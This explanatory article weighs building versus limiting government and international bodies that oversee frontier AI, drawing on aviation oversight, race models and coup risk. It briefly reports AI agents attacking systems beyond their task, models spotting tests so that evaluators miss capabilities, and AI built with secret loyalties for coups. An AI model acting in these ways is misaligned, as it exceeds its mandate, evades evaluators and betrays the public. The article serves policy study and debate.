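# Building or limiting government and international institutions for overseeing advanced AI

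## The question and the bodies it concerns

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make these models and are known as frontier developers. Since 2023, governments have founded offices to test the models, passed laws on how developers must manage risk, and opened talks with one another. The US federal government has also tried to stop states from legislating on AI. These moves reflect a disagreement about whether governments should build more public institutions to oversee AI or limit the ones they have, and about what such institutions need in order to work.

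An institution here is any lasting public arrangement of rules, offices and people for making decisions and carrying them out, such as an agency, inspectorate, testing institute, court or treaty. An oversight body is a public institution that watches, tests, licenses or restricts a technology, and an international body is one that several states create to act among them. *Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021) divides the decisions that founders of an AI institution face into those about its purpose, its geography (who belongs to it and where its rules apply) and its capacity.

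### Capacity and authority

Capacity is what a body can do, which depends on its staff, money, knowledge, equipment and access. Authority is what the law allows it to do, such as demanding documents, fining a company or stopping a release. A body can have either without the other, and American aviation has examples of both.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes but neither regulates transport nor starts enforcement action. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, the board spent a year investigating, reached 75 findings and issued 50 safety recommendations. Six months later, Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, complained that the country was no closer to fixing many of the gaps the investigators had found.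 The board already had a similar grievance over the 25 recommendations it sent to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, after a 2009 crash near Buffalo. The NTSB classes the response to eleven of them as unacceptable, and has closed ten of those while one remains open.

Still, a body without authority can achieve a good deal. By the count in the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, recipients have carried out 82 percent of the more than 12,700 recommendations that the board has closed. (The figure leaves out recommendations still open, and it gives a trivial fix the same weight as an expensive one.)

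The FAA has the opposite problem. It licenses aircraft in the strict sense, meaning that no American manufacturer may sell one until the FAA certifies it. But the FAA has too few people to check everything, so the law lets it delegate certification tasks to the manufacturer's own employees. On the Boeing 737 MAX, it had delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing employees acting for the FAA sometimes withheld important safety information from the agency, because no rule required them to share it. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

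More staff alone might not have prevented this. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, also blamed regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In some cases, FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers. Delegation by itself need not end in disaster. Aviation authorities everywhere practise it, and from 2010 to 2018 only one passenger died in an accident on a US airline. The FAA was weak because it relied on Boeing for the knowledge it needed to use its legal power to refuse.

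Besides capacity and authority, a body's autonomy and its ability to build political support also matter. Fukuyama's *What Is Governance?* (2013) treats a bureaucracy's autonomy as a separate dimension from its capacity. Congress applied a similar idea in 1974, when it moved the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation so that investigators could find fault with the department. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, adds the ability to build political support, without which a body may formally hold a power but never risk using it.

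### What a government can choose

A government has at least seven options, and it can combine them. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a review of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives recent examples of several.

- It can create a new body, as Britain and the United States did with their AI safety institutes.
- It can enlarge or redirect an old one. Britain's institute is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department.
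- It can rely on general law and the courts. In June 2026 the US government used an export control directive to bar non-citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.
- It can forbid lower governments to act. Preemption is a national law's overriding of state laws on the same matter; in 2025 Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and then dropped it.
- It can cut funds. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended limiting federal AI money for states with burdensome AI rules.
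- It can close a body, as Congress did in 1995 with its own Office of Technology Assessment.
- It can leave an international body or refuse to join one.

A government that does nothing has in effect chosen to rely on general law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which California's governor commissioned after vetoing a stricter AI bill, describes the case of Robert Morris, a student whose self-copying program disabled much of the early internet in 1988. No body governed the internet, so prosecutors used a criminal statute. The report concludes that without formal governance, oversight falls largely to courts applying tort, criminal and contract law. Courts mostly act after someone has suffered harm, which is tolerable when the harm is small or money can compensate for it, but much less so when the harm is serious and irreparable.

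The choice between a new body and an existing one is also not obvious. Stix suggests that building from scratch may be quicker and cheaper than reshaping an agency designed for something else. But governments facing a surprise tend to use the institutions they already have, and new ones are hard to change once they exist. Deciding not to create a body can also have lasting effects, since it leaves later officials with fewer institutions to use.

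### Why frontier AI raises the question

Very few organisations can build a frontier model. CAISI's testing agreements cover five companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. This concentration makes a government's job easier in one respect. Parson attributes the good safety records of nuclear power and civil aviation partly to concentration, because a modest number of competent operators are easier to monitor than a large number. But concentration also leaves the knowledge with the companies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), a study of the agencies behind a planned US–China dialogue on AI safety, locates expertise in building and testing frontier models in small teams inside the leading laboratories. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes a chain of dependence in which society relies on governments and governments rely on laboratories.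 An official may therefore have the legal power to intervene in a laboratory but depend on that laboratory to know whether intervention is needed.

The technology also changes quickly enough to upset settled policy. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model able to find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems. The White House had consistently pursued deregulation until then, but CSIS reports that it briefly explored government review of the most capable models before release, then settled on a voluntary scheme by June.

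The effects of AI also cross borders. When a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the discovery affects every country that runs it, and no national regulator governs all the places where companies build such models. One country's restrictions can affect others too. Asia Society suggests that the June export directive may have pushed other countries to evaluate Chinese open-source models, which American rules of that kind do not cover.

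Before a government can oversee AI, it has to define what it is overseeing, which is difficult. Writing before the current generation of models, Parson placed AI among weakly defined technologies, where one name covers many activities and rules tend to cover too much or too little. Lawmakers have responded by setting numerical thresholds. American bills typically apply above a high threshold of computation used in training, sometimes combined with a test of the developer's costs or revenue. The European Union sets a lower computing threshold and lets officials designate smaller models directly. Such thresholds give an oversight body a definite set of companies to oversee, though a fixed number can become outdated.

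### The Collingridge dilemma

This timing problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that early in a technology's life, a society can change it easily but cannot know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are plain, but by then firms have invested, people have arranged their lives around the technology, and control is slow and expensive. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his statement that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908 a government could easily have altered its design and use, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

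The argument is false if taken literally, because it implies that nobody can ever control a technology. Parson describes two kinds of exception. A new machine may do harm by a familiar route, such as the pollutants from burning fuel, and then regulators know what to look for. In other cases, strong control is possible despite poor knowledge of the risks. Nobody can calculate every way a reactor might fail, so operators add layers of redundancy, and people dread an accident so much that hardly anyone opposes strict rules in principle.

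Late control works only if the damage builds gradually and is still reversible when control begins. Parson concedes that a few decades with few deaths may be too short a period to judge the risk of a rare catastrophe. Parson's article counts civil aviation as a success, but it predates the 737 MAX crashes. Frontier AI resembles the favourable cases in having few operators, but some of the feared harms would arise in unfamiliar ways or depend heavily on what users do, and there is no political consensus for strict control.

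Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, observe that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the remedies. The main one is to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. This means keeping several technical options alive, avoiding large sunk costs, and continuing to monitor a technology after it spreads, so that people discover mistakes early and can still correct them. Collingridge also saw that competition between firms or states works against this, because rivals rush to develop one option and stop exploring others.

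The same reasoning applies to oversight bodies. A government that founds an agency early has to guess what the agency will need to do, and may be stuck with the guess. If it waits, it will know better what to build, but may then face developers with more money, users and allies in the legislature. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) explains that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma", in which early action may entrench weak or badly aimed measures, while waiting for fuller evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Both sides can therefore cite Collingridge, those who want to build on how hard late control is and those who want to limit on how little anyone knows early. Which side has the stronger case depends on which mistake would be worse and how easily a government could undo each.

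### Those who understand the models and those who may decide

In both the United States and China, the people best able to evaluate a frontier model mostly lack the power to act on what they find. Asia Society calls this the expertise-authority gap.

CAISI has more skill in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. It cannot license a model or delay its release, and it sees models before release only because the companies have agreed to show them. Bodies with stronger legal powers, such as the National Security Agency, exist for intelligence and cyber operations, which require different skills from judging a model's general behaviour. The one security body with experience of testing models is the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, which has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since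 April 2024. An executive order of June 2026 began a broader classified process, centred on cyber capabilities, that encourages but does not require developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release.

China's government has more direct power over what companies offer the public. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, requires security assessments and approves generative AI services. But the regulator deals mainly with online information and data, and much of the expertise in evaluating frontier risks is in institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which cannot set national policy. The foreign ministry represents China in international talks on AI, but it has neither the technical staff nor the rank to direct the other agencies.

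Asia Society argues that this gap can make diplomacy fail even when leaders want it to succeed. Its main evidence is a single case, the talks on AI that American and Chinese officials held in Geneva in May 2024. The channel did not outlast the change of US administration. Asia Society mainly blames the staffing, which relied on diplomats and generalists, but a new president with different priorities would explain the ending about as well. The two countries' one concrete understanding, a November 2024 affirmation that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, did not require anyone to evaluate a model. The argument is more persuasive for an agreement about which models are too dangerous to release, because that would require such evaluation.

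Keeping expertise and authority apart can make sense. Congress deliberately separated crash investigators from the aviation regulator. The arrangement works when findings reach someone who can act on them in time to make a difference. *Who Can Say No?* stresses that officials may keep their formal authority but lose practical control if a system changes faster than they can understand and challenge it.

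### The main bodies as of December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in backing model evaluation with legal power. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...". Most other bodies can test, advise or report. Asia Society describes the American federal and Chinese bodies as they stood in mid-2026.

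| Body | What it does | Binding power over frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | Tests models and develops standards | None; companies take part by agreement |
| National Security Agency and other US security agencies | Lead classified testing of cyber capabilities, with CAISI | None under the June 2026 order, which is voluntary |
| National Nuclear Security Administration (United States) | Tests models for nuclear and radiological risks | None |
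| State authorities in California, New York and Illinois | Administer laws on developers' safety frameworks | Legal duties on developers; New York's and Illinois's laws start in January 2027 |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Tests frontier models and researches their risks | None |
| AI Office (European Commission) | Supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act | The Commission can demand changes, restrict market access and impose fines |
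| Cyberspace Administration of China | Requires security assessments and clears generative AI services | Can withhold clearance for public services |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Links Chinese research institutes; does no testing itself | None |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (United Nations) | Assesses evidence about AI for governments | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China's plan for an international body in Shanghai; still a proposal in mid-2026 | None in mid-2026 |

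## The argument for building capacity before it is needed

The case for building oversight capacity now, before anyone can be sure that governments will need it, rests on four claims:

1. Frontier developers do not bear all the harm their models may cause, so they take more risk than is good for everyone else.
2. Competition penalises a developer that is more careful than its rivals.
3. A government needs years to assemble the people, knowledge and access that oversight requires.
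4. A government that lacks these in a crisis will act late, crudely or not at all.

The argument depends on all four premises. If developers already had enough reason to be careful, a government would have little to add. A government could also wait until it knew what it wanted if capacity were quick to build.

### Harm to outsiders

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a decision an externality. A 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was a small example. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents hurt no one and did little economic damage. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the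 internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, much of it presumably to people who had no dealings with the developer.

A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models firms that choose how many AI agents to deploy and how much to spend on checking them. In the model, as a firm's liability approaches zero, its spending on checks falls towards the feasible minimum. Liability is also limited because no company can pay out more than it owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats this limit as a lesser problem for frontier AI than the race for market share and rivals' ability to benefit from safety research they did not pay for. It finds much less evidence that companies neglect frequent, minor accidents. The externality argument therefore supports public oversight of rare, severe harms but gives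 little support to a body that polices every faulty product.

### Rivalry between developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) combines externality and rivalry in an economic model. Three labs divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capabilities research. A lab that arrives earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Each lab therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger its speed adds for the group. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule, set to maximise the labs' joint payoff, would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

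The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not forecasts. Gan set the strength of competition so that the model would reproduce the assumed speed. The model is more useful for showing that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all labs, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. The AI Futures Project reached a similar conclusion about a real case, in which Anthropic delayed a major training run by six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gave a median estimate of two to three days for the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities, but suspected that this was slightly too low.

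Companies use the same reasoning about themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it adds that this has not yet happened. A company has an obvious interest in believing that stopping alone would be pointless, but people with no money in AI behave similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were losing the race in a laboratory game were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

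Rivalry does not always lead to recklessness, however. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each race or pause. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Both firms race when the risk is low. When the risk is high, the only stable outcome of the kind the paper studies involves restraint, and at intermediate levels of risk either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that cheats can gain a long lead before the other responds.

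This gives an oversight body the fairly specific job of finding out what the labs have and making it known. But transparency can backfire. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh find that if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race forever. When the firms only partly trust each other, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. The firms stop early again only if detection is quite fast.

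A national body can also set a common rule only for the companies it governs. States compete too, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) observes that people already cite national competitiveness as a reason not to regulate.

### What an unprepared government can do

A central claim of *Radical Optionality* (2026), by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, is that capacity takes years to build. They cite the need to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing, and design powers that are both flexible and lawful. Hiring is the hardest part, because private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. Winter and Bullock give little evidence for the timescale, and a government might find staff more quickly in an emergency by borrowing them from the companies. It would then rely on the companies' own staff to assess them, much as the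 FAA did with Boeing.

An unprepared government may overreact as easily as underreact. Winter and Bullock expect that officials who suddenly grasp the stakes could impose rules that harm industry without helping the public. Agencies with different skills also could not improvise a secure way to share information during an emergency. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) adds that governments tend to react to whichever risk is currently prominent. It recommends working through a broad set of scenarios and choosing capacities that would help in many of them, along with cheap protection against the worst. American and British emergency planners already do this for other hazards.

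A government that waits may also lose the ability to act at all, because an agency founded too late would have little left to control. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) names three ways this could happen: the necessary hardware spreads, algorithms keep improving, or someone releases a catastrophically dangerous model.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock propose avoiding restrictive rules for now while building the ability to impose them well. They assume that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, that its military uses will force some government oversight anyway, and that capacity takes years to build. Their proposal is radical because it would have governments spend almost without limit. They argue that even a five percent chance of improving such a transition would repay the money many times over.

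Most of their proposals concern information. Developers would publish their safety policies and report sensitive details privately to a federal agency. They estimate that a similar Biden-era draft rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Independent auditors would check the reports, and the law would protect employees who disclose serious dangers, even if no law had been broken. Governments would pay for more model testing and write CAISI into law. They would also help laboratories guard their models against theft and create a reserve of private experts to call on in an emergency.

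Winter and Bullock also want agencies rather than legislatures to define which models count as frontier models. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for its leading system. An agency could have changed the threshold quickly, without waiting for the legislature to pass a new bill.

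### The case for restricting first

In its strict form, the precautionary principle forbids an activity until those who want to pursue it prove it safe. For AI this would mean a ban or a demanding licence. Winter and Bullock object that regulation can do harm too, that authoritarian states would carry on regardless, and that AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They also doubt that officials can predict a technology well enough to write good rules early. In 1992 Congress regulated home taping, and the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once. (The milder European version of the principle weighs costs against benefits, and they think it may be compatible with their own view.)

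Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants an "off switch" for AI development. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says a recognised disaster might persuade governments to use it, but cautions that a calamity could come without any such warning.

An off switch is a kind of capacity, so the two camps could agree on much of what to build. But in the meantime, Winter and Bullock would let development continue until the danger is clear, while Lifland would stop it until it is clearly safe. Winter and Bullock argue that supporters of stricter rules should back their programme anyway, because it could actually pass. That is sensible, but if Lifland is right that safety requires many years of slowdown, testing offices and reporting rules will not slow development by themselves.

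### When building pays: an illustration

A simple inequality shows what the argument depends on. Building capacity pays when

p × r × L > c + q × M

Here p is the chance that a dangerous system appears, L is the loss if the government is unprepared, and r is the share of that loss that preparation prevents. On the other side, c is the cost of the capacity, q is the chance that someone misuses it, and M is the harm from that misuse.

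The following numbers are invented for illustration. If, over ten years, p is 10 percent, L is $1,000 billion and r is 20 percent, preparation is worth p × L × r, or $20 billion. If the capacity costs $2 billion and carries a 5 percent chance of misuse costing $100 billion, its total expected cost is $7 billion, which is $13 billion less than the preparation is worth.

| Assumptions | Benefit (p × r × L) | Cost (c + q × M) | Build? |
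|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values: r = 20%, q = 5% | $20 billion | $7 billion | Yes |
| Misuse more likely: r = 20%, q = 15% | $20 billion | $17 billion | Yes, narrowly |
| Preparation also less effective: r = 15%, q = 15% | $15 billion | $17 billion | No |

The conclusion also reverses if q alone rises above 18 percent or r alone falls below 7. The budget matters much less: with the other starting values unchanged, it could rise sevenfold and building would still be worthwhile. Winter and Bullock are therefore right that money is a poor reason to hesitate. But in arguing for almost unlimited spending, they weigh the benefit mainly against wasted money, and misuse is the larger potential harm here. If M were as large as L, as it might be if a government used its control of AI to entrench itself, a 2 percent chance of misuse would make building a mistake.

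A government also cannot choose r and q separately. A testing office with no power to act on its results is hard to abuse, but it may prevent very little. Giving it the power to stop a release would probably raise both r and q. The value of r may also be lower than it looks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss dangerous capabilities.

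### The hammer objection

Officials who have the staff and powers to regulate AI will be more inclined to use them, perhaps too early or for bad reasons. Critics also fear that the institutions will be captured by the companies they regulate, become permanent, and concentrate power.

Winter and Bullock accept that they cannot rule this out, but they reply that hiring experts, testing models and protecting whistleblowers are hard to abuse, and that keeping regulators incompetent is a short-sighted way to prevent overregulation. They leave out broader emergency powers, citing the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic. In that dispute, the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against a domestic company over a contract negotiation.

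The reply works well for the modest measures, but less well for what they prepare for. Winter and Bullock rely on elected officials, including the White House, to restrain overzealous agencies, yet the executive branch was the problem in their own example of abuse. A legislature or a court could still step in, but building up an agency doesn't strengthen either.

### When to use the option

Building regulatory capacity in advance is worthwhile only if institutions can tell when to use it. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the essay, concedes that people may disagree about when AI is advanced enough to make regulation essential. One solution is to write a rule in advance that takes effect once models reach a stated level of ability.

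Anthropic began trying this on itself in 2023. When it revised its policy in February 2026, it reported that the thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show from those tests that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic added its safeguards as a precaution, which a company can do with its own products, but it found that its uncertainty made a weak case for action by governments or other companies.

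A government that wants to block a company's model would face the same ambiguity, and probably a lawsuit. *Capability-Based Planning* suggests agreeing on signposts in advance and reviewing plans whenever events pass one. Officials would then look at the evidence on time, but they would still have to decide what it means, and Lifland sees no way to avoid contested judgement calls given the current state of risk assessment. Barnett thinks it may be impossible to recognise the point after which restraint stops working, and so recommends a conservative approach. Winter and Bullock would delay restrictive rules until the need for them is clear. But if Anthropic's experience is typical, the evidence may still be unclear when restraint stops working.

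## The argument for limiting governments and international bodies

Ambiguous evidence is also a reason to hesitate before creating institutions to oversee AI. If officials cannot tell which models are dangerous, an agency with the power to stop releases will sometimes stop the wrong ones. There are five largely separate arguments for limiting oversight, ranging from objections to any new AI law to objections to a single world authority.

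### Existing law and permissionless innovation

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer has long defended "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can show that they cause serious harm. Bullock explains that, for frontier AI, this would limit governments to enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards. Fraud and hacking are still crimes when someone uses an AI model to commit them, and people hurt by a carelessly designed product can already sue.

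The argument is persuasive because the harm done by a restriction is hard to see. The public knows whom to blame when a regulator approves a product that hurts someone, but nobody knows what they have missed when a rule stops a company from developing a useful medicine. Regulators who are blamed only for harmful approvals will tend to be too strict.

Some libertarians do not want to rely on existing law alone. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes that the incoming Congress is inclined toward heavy regulation but faces a possible presidential veto. Londono sees this as a chance to pass light-touch rules that address the core concerns.

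Relying on existing law still means relying on courts, which usually act too late to prevent irreparable harm. Lawsuits are also unpredictable. One reader of Bullock's article commented that regulating through the threat of lawsuits can deter small firms that could not survive a single large verdict. Bullock's own reply is that some kinds of oversight barely hinder innovation. A developer that has to report risks to an agency can still release its product without permission, so most of Thierer's objection does not apply.

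### Rules for a technology nobody understands yet

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks governments should let a problem take shape before they regulate it. Ball's example is a model that continues to learn after its release. It might do this by keeping ever more text in its working memory or by changing its own parameters as it runs, and the two designs would need quite different rules. With the second, the model in use could soon differ from the one that testers examined. A rule written for the wrong design could also steer companies towards it and help cause the problem the rule was meant to prevent. Ball adds that AI may transform government itself, which makes it odd to extend institutions that may soon be out of date.

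This is a good argument against detailed technical rules but a much weaker one against finding out what developers are doing. Ball seems to agree, having opposed California's SB 1047 but supported its successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

Ball also believes that democratic governments are meant to react to their citizens' demands rather than anticipate them. But democracies maintain armies in peacetime and stockpile vaccines before epidemics. Waiting is sensible when a problem develops slowly enough for people to notice it and respond, and the two sides disagree about whether problems from AI will develop that slowly.

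### Regulatory capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it benefits them. A rule that keeps out new competitors is worth a great deal to each existing firm but costs each customer only a little, so the firms have a strong reason to organise and lobby for it, while the customers hardly notice.

Frontier AI fits this theory well. The industry has a few rich companies, and officials depend on them for knowledge, much as the FAA depended on Boeing. If a licence required a year of testing, today's leading companies could afford the lawyers and evaluators, but a new company might not. The leading companies could then support strict rules in the name of safety and benefit from having fewer competitors.

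How serious this is depends on the rule. The cost of computer chips already keeps most firms out of frontier development, so requiring occasional reports to an agency adds very little to the barrier, and lawmakers can exempt small developers. Licensing is more likely to keep firms out. But companies can also influence a government that has no AI regulator, for instance by lobbying Congress to preempt state laws, and an agency with its own experts is harder to capture than one that has to borrow them. Stigler's theory is therefore a reason to be wary of licensing, but it gives little support to keeping testing offices small.

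### Powers that outlast emergencies

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs described a ratchet effect in which governments expand during wars and depressions, then shrink only partway back when the crisis passes. On this view, powers that a government acquired after an AI disaster would probably outlast the emergency, and later officials could use them for other purposes.

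People often combine this with the simpler belief that government agencies never die. Its best-known source is Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). *Are Government Organization Immortal?; Bureaucracy*, a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, took Kaufman's answer to be yes. Kaufman compared the federal agencies that existed in 1923 with those of 1973 and found that only 27 had disappeared. But this method favoured survivors because it missed any agency founded after 1923 and closed before 1973.

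Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this bias by following 426 agencies, all created between 1946 and 1997, from their start. By the end of 1997, 251 had ended. (That is 59 percent, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reports, though Lewis gives 62.) Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, come closer to testing Higgs's argument, because they studied bodies created in an emergency. They followed the 63 that the American government set up during the Depression, in Franklin Roosevelt's first term. Just over half lasted twelve years or less. Sixteen still existed in 2007, including the Securities and Exchange Commission.

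International organisations can also cease to exist, and those that do last 23 years on average. *What Kills International Organizations?*, by the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, identifies outside shocks as a leading cause.

| Bodies | Number | Ended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies existing in 1923 (Kaufman) | 175 | 27 by 1973 | 15% |
| US bodies created 1933–36 (Boin and colleagues) | 63 | 47 by 2007 | 75% |
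| US agencies created 1946–97 (Lewis) | 426 | 251 by 1997 | 59% |
| International organisations founded 1815–2005 | 561 | 218 by 2015 | 39% |

The shares are not directly comparable, since the periods differ, but they are high enough to show that public bodies do close. They are weaker evidence on Higgs's claim, which concerns powers, because a government that closes an agency usually gives its work to another one. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, and created a Surface Transportation Board to carry out its remaining functions. Lewis counts such a case as a death. Similarly, of the 218 international organisations that ended, 61 had successors and another 40 merged with or joined other bodies. A government could therefore close an AI agency and keep every power the agency had used.

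Closure also doesn't reliably remove the bodies that work badly. Among British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012, those that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than the others. Politics matters more. Lewis found that an agency's risk of closure rises by about 67 percent under a president from a different party than the one in office at its founding. A determined majority can close or shrink many agencies. The conservative Heritage Foundation reviewed 36 independent agencies that it had wanted Congress to close in 1995 and whose budgets Congress set each year. Congress closed 13, cut 12 by at least a tenth and left the other 11 largely unchanged.

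Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. Writing CAISI into law, as Winter and Bullock propose, would thus make it more durable, which is an advantage if CAISI does useful work and a drawback if it does not.

An obvious remedy is a sunset clause, which ends a body or power on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. The evidence for it is modest. The eleven Depression-era bodies with such clauses lasted almost 22 years on average, compared with about 30 for the rest. Eleven cases are too few to prove much, but they show that lawmakers can keep renewing a temporary body for a long time. A sunset clause at least requires them to vote to keep the body. To address Higgs's problem, the clause should cover the powers as well as the agency.

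### Control of AI as a route to tyranny

The most serious fear is that a state or world body that controls advanced AI could become tyrannical. This would make M, the harm from misuse in the previous section's inequality, enormous.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers have to obey orders and civil servants have to carry them out, so any of them can refuse. In South Korea in 2024, Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recalls, several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. AI systems that replaced such people might simply obey. *AI-Enabled Coups* names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the likeliest plotters, and describes three ways in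 which AI could help them:

- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to that leader alone.
- Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve the public, and these could pass from one generation of AI to the next.
- A small group could keep the most powerful systems for itself and use them to design weapons, plan strategy or break into military computers.

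All of this assumes AI far more capable than anything available when Forethought wrote, and the first two also assume that governments or armies are using it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states have treated their citizens well partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI met those needs instead, governments might have less and less reason to care about voters, even if elections continued and no coup took place.

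Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, extends the worry to international bodies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. If the first project to build AGI improved its systems very quickly, the project might become so much stronger than everyone else that it was in effect a world government. The note suggests dividing control among several democratic countries, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. It also suggests giving the arrangement an expiry date, after which the members would have to renegotiate it. The founders of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, did the same.

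Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI. They respond to the worry about government power in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, an online supplement to their book. They point out that governments already ban some dangerous technologies, such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. They also argue that enforcement need not intrude on ordinary people, because building a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. The treaties they want would forbid governments to build superintelligence too.

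This is a good answer for a ban, at least for now. But Yudkowsky and Soares accept that in ten years a home computer might be enough for significant AI development, unless governments also restrict progress in chips and algorithms. A ban would then have to cover much more research or extend to computers in private homes. Their answer also doesn't help anyone who wants governments to license advanced AI or run their own project, since governments would then control the technology instead of giving it up.

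Forethought wants more technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature, because company leaders could also seize power, and weak governments would be less able to stop them. It does not conclude that governments should do less. It would avoid a single centralised AI project unless other dangers made one necessary. But even modest oversight can concentrate access. Forethought notes that the June 2026 executive order gives parts of the US government privileged early access to new models, and much of what those agencies do is secret.

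### The narrow corridor

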